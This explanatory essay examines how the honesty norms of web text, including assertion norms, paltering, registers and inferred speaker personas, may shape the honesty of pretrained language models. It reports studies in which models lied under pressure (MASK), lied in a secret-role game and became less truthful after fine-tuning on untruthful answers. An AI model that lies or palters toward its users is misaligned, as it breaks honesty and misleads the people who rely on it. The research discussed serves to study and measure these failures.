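# How the honesty norms of web text shape pretrained language models

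## Pretrained models and the norms of assertion

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it to predict a huge body of existing writing, much of it from the web, and then shape it into a chatbot. The writers of that text include encyclopedia editors, scientists, shops, campaign groups, novelists, anonymous commenters and people padding out pages to rank higher in search results. They work under different rules about truth. Making up a date breaks the rules of an encyclopedia but not those of a novel, and advertising copy falls somewhere in between.

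Philosophers call a rule of this kind a norm of assertion, meaning a standard that people in a given setting expect speakers to meet when they state something. A model trained on text from so many settings might learn a general tendency toward strategic assertion, which means choosing what to state for its effect on the audience rather than for its truth or relevance. Or it might learn only that certain speakers do this, and when. These outcomes are very different for someone who asks a chatbot a plain question, but they are hard to tell apart from the outside.

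### From next-token prediction to an assistant

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares that forecast with the token that actually comes next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. Averaged over a document of T tokens, it is

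L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that gave the actual token a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 at that position; at a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6. The training program nudges the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this across the whole corpus.

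The training loss depends on how well the model predicts the text, not on whether the text is true. Suppose that after certain opening words, 70% of documents repeat a myth and 30% correct it. Let q be those frequencies and p the model's forecast. The expected loss is then H(q) + KL(q‖p). The first term depends only on the text. The second measures the mismatch between forecast and text, and is zero only when p equals q. So the ideal predictor gives the myth a probability of 70%, even if the network also contains all the information needed to recognize the myth as false. But these frequencies change with everything on the page so far, including the headline, the brand name and the tone.

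Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of this process. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes runs on trillions of tokens, far beyond the 20 or so tokens per parameter that would make the best use of training compute. Developers accept the extra training because the finished model then takes less compute to run. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, as in a quiz, because web pages do both.

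Many developers now add midtraining before they turn a pretrained model into an assistant. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly comes from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description and has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with less data than the first and more than the second. The data is weighted toward code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions and responses, but still includes some general web text. Midtraining is meant to strengthen particular skills, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, while keeping the general ones, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, mainly by fine-tuning it on example responses and by reinforcement learning,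 which adjusts the model according to a reward.

If midtraining includes instruction-formatted data, a "base" model has already been trained to write in something close to an assistant's voice. So if a recent base model answers questions soberly, an experimenter can't assume that web text alone is the cause.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A model is truthful when its statements match the facts. It is honest when its statements match what it represents as true and it has no intent to mislead. It is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims to which it assigns 70% probability are true.

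The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that learned a figure of 9% in training and reports it is honest but wrong. If the same model inflates the figure in a speech for a politician who wants the problem to look bigger, and happens to write 11.4%, the statement is true but the model has been dishonest. Calibration is distinct from both truth and honesty. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but misleads people on mornings when the radar already shows a storm overhead.

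A language model must be calibrated to text to achieve low loss. If 70% of the relevant documents repeat a myth, a model that gives the myth a 70% probability matches those documents exactly. Whether its confidence also matches the world depends on how often documents of that kind are right.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested honesty separately from accuracy. They first pressured a model to state something false, for instance in a press statement. Then they asked it about the same fact neutrally three times and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. Statements that contradicted this belief counted as lies, but evasions and cases where the model had no stable belief did not. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). None of the leading models of early 2025 was explicitly honest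 in more than 46% of cases.

These were finished assistants, so the result mixes the effects of pretraining with those of everything after it. The definition of belief is also somewhat questionable here, because the test treats the model's neutral answer as its real view and measures departures from that answer under pressure. If web text has already skewed the neutral answer, the test counts the skew as belief and the model passes.

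### What speakers owe their hearers

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the classic account of what speakers expect from one another. Grice argues that conversation is usually cooperative, meaning that people shape what they say to the accepted purpose of the exchange. Several maxims follow from this. The maxim of Quality concerns truth and has two parts: "Do not say what you believe to be false" and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." Grice thought the first part so basic that the other maxims might apply only once a speaker satisfies it.

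Speakers can fail to follow a maxim in several ways, and the differences matter for web text. They can violate it quietly, which is liable to mislead. They can opt out openly, for example by saying "my lips are sealed". They can also flout it so blatantly that the hearer looks for another meaning, as with irony. Grice also admitted that his scheme was too narrow because it treated talk as an efficient exchange of information. It would need widening to cover attempts to influence what others do, which make up much of the commercial web.

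Timothy Williamson later proposed a stricter rule, the knowledge norm, under which speakers should assert something only if they know it. Some of the evidence comes from how people respond to assertions. "How do you know?" is a fair reply even to someone who never claimed to know, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* points out, and a speaker who answers "well, I think so" has retreated to a weaker claim. It also seems wrong to tell a friend flatly that their lottery ticket lost when your only evidence is the odds, however long those are.

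Critics find the rule too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the case of someone who reads 4:35 off a café clock that stopped days ago, when the time happens to be 4:35. This person doesn't know the time, yet telling it to a stranger seems proper. Rival norms require only truth, or only belief, or only justification. The case of Stella, a creationist schoolteacher, supports the justification norm. Because she recognizes that the evidence points to evolution, she tells her class that humans evolved. She doesn't believe it, but most people feel she was right to say it. Her case is awkward for any definition of honesty that rests on belief alone, including the one above, although she doesn't want to mislead anyone.

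On the usual version of these accounts, something is an assertion because it is subject to the norm, so an assertion that breaks the norm is still an assertion. For the question of fiction and advertising, this matters more than which norm is correct.

A lie directly violates the norm of assertion. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, break it into an intent to deceive, words that are literally false, and a hearer who ends up with a false impression. The liar is bound by the norm because they are making an assertion, and the lie works only because the hearer assumes that the norm holds.

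A novel doesn't break the norms of assertion. The opening sentence of *The Hobbit* has the grammar of a report about a creature living in a hole, but Tolkien wasn't telling anyone that such a creature existed. In *The logical status of fictional discourse*, John Searle asks how "red" can still mean red in "Little Red Riding Hood" if the rules that normally tie the word to its meaning are not in force. He answers that the author only pretends to assert. On a rival view, the author invites readers to make-believe. Bergman and Franzén (2022), in *The force of fictional discourse*, find both views unsatisfactory, but Tolkien doesn't vouch for the hobbit's existence on either one. Fictional falsehoods also aren't lies, on the view that Marsili calls assertionist, because nobody genuinely asserted them.

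Advertisements are harder to judge. When a dealer calls a used car a "cream puff" or a restaurant calls its own sandwich "famous," nearly everyone discounts the words, and Schauer and Zeckhauser doubt that this counts as even mild deception. They give clearer examples of deception under the name paltering, such as an advertiser who prints a government warning about mail tampering on an envelope and omits the return address so that the letter looks official, though every word on the envelope may be true. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines the practice as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression, which distinguishes it from both lying and keeping quiet. For example, a recruiter with one acceptable candidate palters by telling her, accurately, that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews, which leads her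 to think she has rivals.

Paltering complies with the wording of Quality but defeats its purpose. Most measurements also fail to detect it. MASK is designed to count only explicit falsehoods, so a model that had learned to write like the recruiter could score as entirely honest.

In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt (1988) distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true and hides that indifference. Frankfurt took advertising and public relations as classic examples, which seems only half right, because a copywriter whose lawyers check every sentence cares a great deal about literal truth and is paltering instead. Frankfurt also wrote that people produce bullshit whenever circumstances require them to talk without knowing what they are talking about. This fits language models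 uncomfortably well, since a next-token predictor has to produce a forecast at every position, whatever it does or doesn't represent about the subject. Researchers have since proposed a "Bullshit Index" to measure models' indifference to truth.

Whether a model can assert anything is disputed. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) holds that asserting requires an ability to transmit knowledge, and that current models lack it. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses another view, on which a speaker can assert only if the people it talks to can sanction it for breaking the norms, and current chatbots don't qualify. If either view is right, a chatbot that produces a false sentence is not, strictly speaking, lying. But its users take its sentences as assertions and act on them, so it is still worth asking which norm those sentences conform to.

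"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences of this form built on 200 different propositions. When the context made clear that the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the share of "yes, that makes sense" answers rose by 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and 40 with it off. The same change of context added only 6 and 15 points, respectively, for an ordinary coherent sentence. So the models distinguish asserting a sentence from merely saying it aloud, the same distinction that separates writing fiction from lying.

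Zheng and colleagues then asked which sentences a speaker could say in various states of evidence and belief. Given a speaker in Stella's position, with evidence for one thing and a belief in the opposite, the models had her state the belief, which amounts to applying a belief norm rather literally. But when they had to infer a speaker's state from a sentence, their answers didn't match that norm. Their written reasoning suggests why. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their traces, and the models seem to have learned his paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. All 12 models are assistants with a reasoning mode, so the finding can't be attributed to pretraining, though it is what one might expect from pretraining. Grice noted that people follow the maxims partly out of habit learned in childhood, and he looked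 for a reason why they *should* follow them. Text prediction can teach a model the habit, as well as what people have written about the reason.

### Three hypotheses

The question "Does vitamin C prevent colds?" illustrates what a model's behavior inherits from these norms. For most people, regular doses don't prevent colds, but a supplement seller would rather say, truthfully, that vitamin C supports normal immune function. If, to use invented numbers, sellers write a fifth of the relevant text and shade the answer this way 80% of the time, while everyone else does so 5% of the time, then 20% of the answers in the corpus are shaded.

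The average hypothesis is that the model learns the overall level of honesty in its training text and applies it in every context. Frankfurt feared a similar effect in people, that too much talk without regard for truth weakens the habit of attending to how things are. The conditional hypothesis is that the model learns how honest each kind of speaker is and follows whichever speaker the context suggests. How it infers the speaker is a separate problem. The default hypothesis is that the model responds to cues in the same way, but pretraining also gives it a settled disposition that shows when the context offers no cues.

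The question can appear on its own, midway down a supplement shop's product page, or under a heading in an encyclopedia. The predicted shares of shaded answers in each case are as follows.

| Hypothesis | Neutral | Promotional | Encyclopedic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Conditional | about 20%, as a blend of likely speakers | 80% | 5% |
| Default | one settled rate, not necessarily 20% | 80% | 5% |

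The training objective favors the conditional hypothesis over the average one. With these numbers, a model that ignores the speaker has an expected loss of about 0.50 on the choice between a shaded and a straight answer, while a model that uses the speaker has a loss of about 0.26. Training will therefore strongly favor using the speaker wherever the cues are clear. But the cues are often unclear, and one set of parameters has to model every kind of page, so some patterns from one kind of speaker may well leak into predictions for another.

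The average and conditional hypotheses predict the same number in the neutral column, so a benchmark made up entirely of plain questions can't separate them. It is also hard to tell a default from a blend by looking at a single topic. A better test would be to add a lot of mattress advertising to the training data and then ask the model about volcanoes. On the conditional hypothesis, its answers should not change, because mattress sellers seldom write about volcanoes. If only the plain answers shifted, that would point to a default. If the encyclopedic answers shifted as well, that would point to an average.

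No prompt is completely neutral, even a bare question. A question about vitamin C looks a lot like the title of a health page, and for a finished chatbot, the chat format itself is a strong cue about who is speaking.

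## What kinds of speech web training data contains

The text a base model writes after a bare question about vitamin C depends on which health pages were in its training data and who wrote them. This is hard to find out for a modern corpus. Older collections came in labeled parts. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) combines 22 named sources, including Wikipedia, patents, court opinions and film subtitles, and lists the share of each. Most developers now take the bulk of their text from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. It has no description of its contents, so researchers have to sort the pages to learn what kinds of speech they contain.

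### Web pages by format

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats, after removing duplicates and obvious junk. Format means a page's style, purpose and origin, which is close to what linguists call register. They used Llama 3.1 405B to label a sample of 100,000 pages, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce those labels and ran it on the whole corpus. The small model's format labels matched the large model's on 91.8% of the pages that the large model labeled with high confidence, but those were only 79% of pages. The estimates of each category's share are therefore approximate, especially for the small categories.

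Many developers score every page of a corpus like this with a quality filter and train only on the best pages. The FineWeb-Edu filter is a small model that predicts how educational a larger model would rate a page. The DCLM-fasttext filter scores a page by how closely its words and word pairs resemble those in a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Wettig and colleagues applied each filter to their corpus, kept the top-scoring 30 billion tokens and counted the formats again.

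| Format | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Organizations' own news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
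| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Organizations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

The other twelve formats, such as tutorials, site maps, transcripts and legal notices, account for the remaining quarter of the unfiltered corpus.

Before filtering, individual bloggers are by far the most common speakers. Text in which an organization sells something or describes itself (product pages, organizations' news and "about" pages, spam and ads) makes up 18.8%, about three times as much as knowledge articles and academic writing together. These categories are imprecise, though. For example, product pages include university course descriptions, and some personal bloggers have sponsors.

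Both filters sharply cut this commercial and promotional text, to 8.6% under FineWeb-Edu and 5.1% under DCLM-fasttext. But FineWeb-Edu quadruples the share of knowledge articles and reduces the shares of fiction and chatter, while DCLM-fasttext nearly triples the share of creative writing and raises that of comment sections by half. Two base models trained on "filtered web text" may therefore have learned from quite different mixes of speakers. FineWeb-Edu also more than doubles the share of health pages, from 6.5% to 14.3%, so the training data for a model that uses it contains proportionally more text about things like vitamin C, and presumably less of that text comes from shops.

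Neither filter checks whether a page is true. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that a document can score well on educational value and still have a heavy commercial bias. A supplement shop's clear, friendly explanation of the immune system would probably get through.

The filters also select among pages of the same format, which the table can't show. Wettig and colleagues matched each filter's mix of topics and formats but drew pages at random within those categories. This recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on benchmarks but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's, so much of the second filter's effect comes from which pages it selects within each category. Because its standard for quality is mostly chatbot conversation, it may well favor pages that already sound a bit like an assistant. That would be one more reason not to attribute a recent base model's manner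 to the web itself.

### How much of the web is trying to persuade

Other surveys give very different figures for persuasion. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used HPLT v2, a corpus that draws on the Internet Archive as well as Common Crawl. Its English part contains about 421 billion tokens of "informational persuasion", meaning advertisements and commercial sites. It also contains 416 billion tokens of opinion, 545 billion of narrative, which covers news and many blogs, and 695 billion of informational description. Another 306 billion are machine translation, which has no human speaker in the usual sense.

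These counts don't convert into percentages, because an automatic classifier gave each page any number of labels, including none. Description even has more tokens (781 billion) than informational description (695 billion), the category it nominally belongs to.

Biber, Egbert and Davies used nearly the same categories in *Exploring the composition of the searchable web* and found far less persuasion. They collected pages in late 2012 through Google searches for common strings such as "is not the", and paid four ordinary web users to classify each page. Of the 48,571 pages, 31.2% were narrative (mostly news and sports), 14.5% were informational description, 11.2% were opinion and only 1.6% were informational persuasion. Persuasion is about a twentieth the size of narrative in this survey, compared with more than three quarters in HPLT.

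Part of the gap exists because Biber and colleagues left out pop-ups, pages with fewer than 75 words and pages that are mostly pictures, and because their text-extraction software dropped the ads in the margins. They also counted pages, whereas the HPLT figures are based on tokens.

But much of it comes from how readers classified the pages. A page counted as persuasion only if at least three of its four readers said so, and they seldom did. All four chose persuasion for 216 pages. For another 4,506, only one reader did, and the others often chose information or opinion. The published counts imply that if one reader's vote were enough, the share would rise from 1.6% to at least 12%, close to the share of product pages in the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.26 for persuasion, compared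 with 0.86 for forum discussions and 0.82 for lyrics and poems.

People recognize a poem at once, but they often can't agree on whether a page about a hotel is describing it or selling it, and copywriters often intend that ambiguity. This is a problem for the conditional hypothesis, which requires a model to tell a seller from an explainer. A model trains on far more pages than any of these readers saw and may pick up cues that they missed, but the boundary it has to learn is still unclear in the data.

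A model generally can't infer who is speaking from a page's topic alone, either. Wettig and colleagues found topic and format to be nearly independent across their corpus, with a normalized mutual information of about 0.10, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Some formats are exceptions, such as technical documentation, which is mostly about software.

Many pages also contain more than one kind of speech. The readers split between two or three registers in 29.2% of cases, and Biber and colleagues argue that many of these pages do mix purposes, such as a news report with a strong slant or a travel story that doubles as a guide. A third of the narrative pages had reader comments underneath. Reporters and commenters follow different norms of assertion, but a classifier that labels whole pages gives them the same label.

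### Why a register's share doesn't measure dishonesty

Let wᵣ be the share of a corpus that belongs to register r, and let dᵣ be the share of assertions in that register that are strategic. If registers contain assertions in roughly equal density, the overall level of strategic assertion in the corpus is

D = Σᵣ wᵣ · dᵣ

The surveys estimate w. None of them estimates d, and the name of a register is a poor guide to it.

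A mattress seller's page may contain only true sentences about dimensions, materials and price, yet mislead buyers by leaving out that the foam sags within a year. Most sentences in a short story are false, but the author isn't claiming that they are true. Counting false sentences would therefore wrongly rank the story as less honest than the seller's page.

Fiction is also scarcer on the web than in some training sets. Biber and colleagues found only 117 short stories and 32 novels among their pages, while books and subtitles make up 16.5% of the text in the Pile. These sources mix fiction with nonfiction, but Gao and colleagues chose the largest book collection partly to help models learn coherent storytelling. A developer who adds books to a web crawl can therefore greatly increase its share of fiction without adding much strategic assertion.

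Suppose, using the invented numbers from the vitamin C example, that pages in the four commercial and promotional formats shade the truth 80% of the time and all other pages 5% of the time. Then D is about 19% in the unfiltered corpus, 11% after FineWeb-Edu and 9% after DCLM-fasttext. On the average hypothesis, filtering would cut shading by about half in every context, even when the model is writing a product page. On the conditional hypothesis, product pages would stay at 80% and encyclopedia entries at 5%, and only the answers to bare questions would improve. The true rates are unknown, and the filters probably also change d by removing the crudest sales pages, but the two predictions differ enough to test. Wettig and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on all three versions of the corpus but tested only the models' abilities.

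Idahl and colleagues come closer to labeling d. They grade each document's commercial bias, meaning commercial influence on its objectivity, on a five-step scale, and they label the document's type separately. They have released annotations for more than three billion documents, all produced by a small model trained on the labels of larger ones. An experimenter could use grades like these to remove only the slanted product pages and keep the rest, which a format label doesn't allow.

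Commercial bias differs from dishonesty. A gushing advertisement may be more biased than a discreet one but mislead fewer people, because readers discount it. Idahl and colleagues say that marketing-dominated text "may degrade model objectivity", but they offer this as a reason for the label and don't test it.

### Models trained on a single register

Myntti and colleagues varied the register of the training text directly. They trained twelve models of 1.71 billion parameters, each for 100 billion tokens on a single category of text. For comparison, they trained another on a random sample of the full corpus. They also tried several blends of categories.

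| Training text | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Instructions, descriptions and opinion, blended | 47.5% |
| Random sample of the full corpus | 45.7% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained on persuasive text was among the worst, and did worse than random guessing on the harder of two sets of science questions. The model trained on opinion text ranked fourth of the thirteen models not trained on blends, which surprised Myntti and colleagues. Adding opinion text to a blend of instructions and descriptions raised the average score from 46.6% to 47.5%, the best in the study.

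All nine benchmarks measure ability, not honesty. They test whether a model can complete a paragraph sensibly, reason about objects and social situations, work out what a pronoun refers to and answer exam questions. The results therefore don't show that advertising makes a model less honest or that frank opinion makes it more honest. The persuasion model may have failed the science questions simply because shops don't write much about science. The opinion register also includes reviews and sermons, whose writers often want to win people over, so the ranking wouldn't track strategic assertion very well even if the benchmarks measured something related to honesty.

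These models would be difficult to test for honesty anyway. They averaged just under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. A model can't strategically misstate a fact it doesn't represent, and models this weak represent few of the facts an honesty test would ask about.

The benchmarks affect what later models train on. Wettig and colleagues used the same nine benchmarks and searched for the mixture of formats that would do best on two of them. The resulting mixture contained almost no spam, user reviews or fiction and a great deal of academic writing and tutorials. Developers who choose data this way also choose whose speech a model learns from, without measuring how that affects the model's honesty.

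### The Enron emails

The Pile includes emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists 517,401 of these documents, totaling 0.88 GiB. Gao and colleagues added them as examples of email, which their other sources mostly lacked, and gave them a weight of 0.14% in the final mixture.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, put the figure at about 0.16% and suggest that these emails offered models "a direct pathway" to learning deceptive patterns and strategies. They make this suggestion in an appendix and don't test it. Their experiments use a party game in which a model with a secret role has to say which side it is on. All 38 models lied at least once, but the main prompt told them to play ruthlessly to win, and DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that they therefore can't claim that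 the deception arose spontaneously. They also accept that they can't confirm what most of the models trained on.

The conjecture doesn't look very likely. Most of half a million office emails are presumably about meetings and routine business. A misleading email about the company's finances resembles any other email about finances to a next-token predictor, unless the model connects it with what other documents report about Enron. The Pile also has more than a hundred times as much text from books and subtitles, where characters often lie and readers can usually tell from the story that they are lying. Another 6% of the Pile is court opinions, many of which explain in detail who deceived whom and how. These texts seem like better sources than the emails for a model to learn about deception.

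A small share doesn't rule the idea out, since rare text can sometimes have large effects. The direct test would be to train two models on the Pile, one without the emails, and compare how often they mislead people in situations unrelated to email or energy trading.

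## How a model infers who is speaking

Web pages seldom carry a label stating what their authors wanted from the reader. To predict a seller's text differently from an encyclopedist's, a model has to infer from the words on the page which of them is writing.

### A weighted mixture of speakers

Suppose that every text comes from one of several types of speaker. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance that a continuation y follows a context x is

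P(y | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · P(y | s, x)

where s runs over the types. The first factor is the probability that a speaker of type s wrote the context. The second is the probability that such a speaker would continue with y.

Suppose encyclopedic writers produce 70% of the pages about a mattress whose foam sags within a year, and promotional writers produce the other 30%. Encyclopedic writers mention the flaw with probability 0.9, and promotional writers with probability 0.1. Without any cue about who wrote a page, the probability that it mentions the flaw is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

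Suppose the page opens with a phrase that is nine times as likely in promotional text as in encyclopedic text, perhaps "sleep like never before". Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a promotional writer by nine, from 0.3 : 0.7 to 2.7 : 0.7, which gives promotional writers a weight of about 79% and encyclopedic ones 21%. The probability of a mention falls to 0.21 × 0.9 + 0.79 × 0.1, or about 0.26. It falls only because the weights on the speakers have changed, since the model has the same information about the foam as before.

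A second phrase of the same strength would lower the figure to 0.12 if the two phrases were independent evidence. But selling phrases tend to appear together, so the second adds less evidence than the first.

The model's own output also becomes part of the context. If the model happens to mention the flaw after that opening phrase, the weight on an encyclopedic writer rises back to 70%. If it omits the flaw, the weight on a promotional writer rises to 97%, which makes further omissions more likely. Two samples from the same prompt can therefore end up in quite different voices.

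The three hypotheses about honesty differ on how these weights respond to context. Under the average hypothesis, the weights equal the corpus shares in every context. Under the conditional hypothesis, they change with the evidence in the context. Under the default hypothesis, they also change with strong evidence, but when the evidence is weak they differ from the corpus shares.

The formula itself is not evidence for any of this. It holds for every probability distribution and every way of sorting authors into types, however arbitrary, so a model that predicts text well will fit it no matter what happens inside the network. Experiments are needed to find out whether the network computes anything like P(s | x) and uses it.

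### Language models as models of agents

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that when language models predict the next word, they at least sometimes, and approximately, infer something about the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context. These inferences then shape the text they generate. If a page begins by asserting that rutabagas are sentient, predicting the rest well requires some information about what else a person with that belief would write, even though the belief is false and very rare in the training data.

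Andreas demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a second set that contradicts the first, and the rest believe both sets. Each article has one author and lists ten statements, without indicating which group the author belongs to. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design than today's transformers, on 10,000 of these articles.

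Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. Andreas also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. The probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the activations at an article's fifth token. When the network started from the average activations for the first type of author, it wrote statements of that type 89% of the time. So the activations both encoded the author's type and controlled what the network wrote.

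Andreas argued that if a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect a model trained on it to have one belief of its own about a disputed statement. The beliefs belong to the speakers it imitates. This is a problem for honesty tests such as MASK, which treat a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief. A base model's answer may be only the belief of whichever speaker it infers from the question.

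In a better-known case, which used real text, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings, and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. It predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and holding it at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. Because the neuron tracks the attitude a reviewer expresses, it would presumably have the same value for a paid reviewer's praise as for a delighted customer's.

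Andreas admitted that these experiments cover only limited aspects of what speakers believe and want. The paper's sample texts, in which a physicist and a novice make different predictions about a falling leaf, also come from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already fine-tuned.

### Do large pretrained models do this?

If each new statement in a prompt multiplies the odds on a speaker by a similar factor, the model's belief about who is speaking should follow an S-shaped curve, barely changing at first, then switching rapidly, then leveling off. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tests this account on prompts with up to 128 examples of how a given persona responds. A persona is a cluster of speaker traits that a model infers from context and continues in its output. The models' behavior did switch sharply as examples accumulated.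 In the same account, steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, works like a change in the prior probability of a persona, while examples work through the likelihood.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a more direct measurement, taken from the internal states of 12 pretrained models. For each of three personas, the researchers averaged a model's state after 128 first-person statements. They then expressed the model's state during a new series of statements as a weighted blend of those averages. By the end of the series, the weight on the correct persona averaged 0.96. The experiment confirms that the weights move toward the correct persona, but it can't show how closely the model follows Bayes' rule along the way, because a pretrained model's prior over personas is unknown.

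*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence about pretraining. It uses intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 3, whose training data is all public, and excludes everything from midtraining onward. This removes the worry that a recent "base" model has already learned an assistant's voice.

In one test, the prompt contains 90 to 102 biographical facts about a historical figure, none of which identifies the person alone. For Adolf Hitler, the facts include his dog's name and an alias he used when traveling. The model must then answer as that person. From about 2 trillion training tokens onward, the 32-billion-parameter model gave the right name around 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the name of his doctor, varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were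 stable throughout.

The model consistently recognized the speaker (the first factor in the mixture) but did not consistently use what it had learned about him (the second). A base model might similarly recognize a sales page without reliably writing like a salesperson. A measurement of this at a single checkpoint may also differ considerably from one taken a few billion training tokens later.

### A truthful persona

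Identity and mood are easier to infer than truthfulness. No source on the web is right about everything, so a model can't learn what is true by relying on one author for every topic. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models instead group sources that tend to be truthful into a persona, using features their texts share, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A public health agency and a broadcaster would then belong to a truthful persona, and conspiracy sites to an untruthful one. The model could expect a source to be truthful on a topic it had never seen that source cover, provided its training data contained true statements about the topic from other sources.

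Joshi and colleagues use "truthful" to mean consistent with what most experts in a field agree on. Truthfulness in this sense differs from honesty, because a sincere conspiracy theorist belongs to the untruthful persona, and someone who misleads with carefully chosen true statements could pass for a member of the truthful one.

Joshi and colleagues looked for these personas in Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on example answers from an OpenAI model. Alpaca answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and an automatic judge marked each answer as truthful or untruthful. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the mark from Alpaca's activations on the question, before it began to answer.

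The best probe, at layer 17, reached a weighted F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds. The score was at chance on the instruction that preceded every question and peaked at the question's last token. It was above chance on five of the six largest topics, so the probe wasn't only detecting subjects on which Alpaca does badly.

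Joshi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model infers a persona while reading the question. A simpler explanation is that the probe detects whether Alpaca is likely to answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained question-only probes on ordinary trivia. These probes predicted whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly, including on other sets of factual questions. A trivia question offers little evidence about whether its author is truthful, so those probes probably detect something like difficulty, and the Alpaca probe may partly do the same.

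The second experiment is stronger because it changes the model's behavior. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The test questions were factually unrelated to the training questions. For example, learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help answer whether one day's weather reflects the climate. They also fine-tuned Alpaca on untruthful answers and, as controls, on equally large samples of two general question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. They ran a further test on 83 questions about misconceptions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. The table gives the share of truthful answers.

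| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human raters | BIG-bench, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

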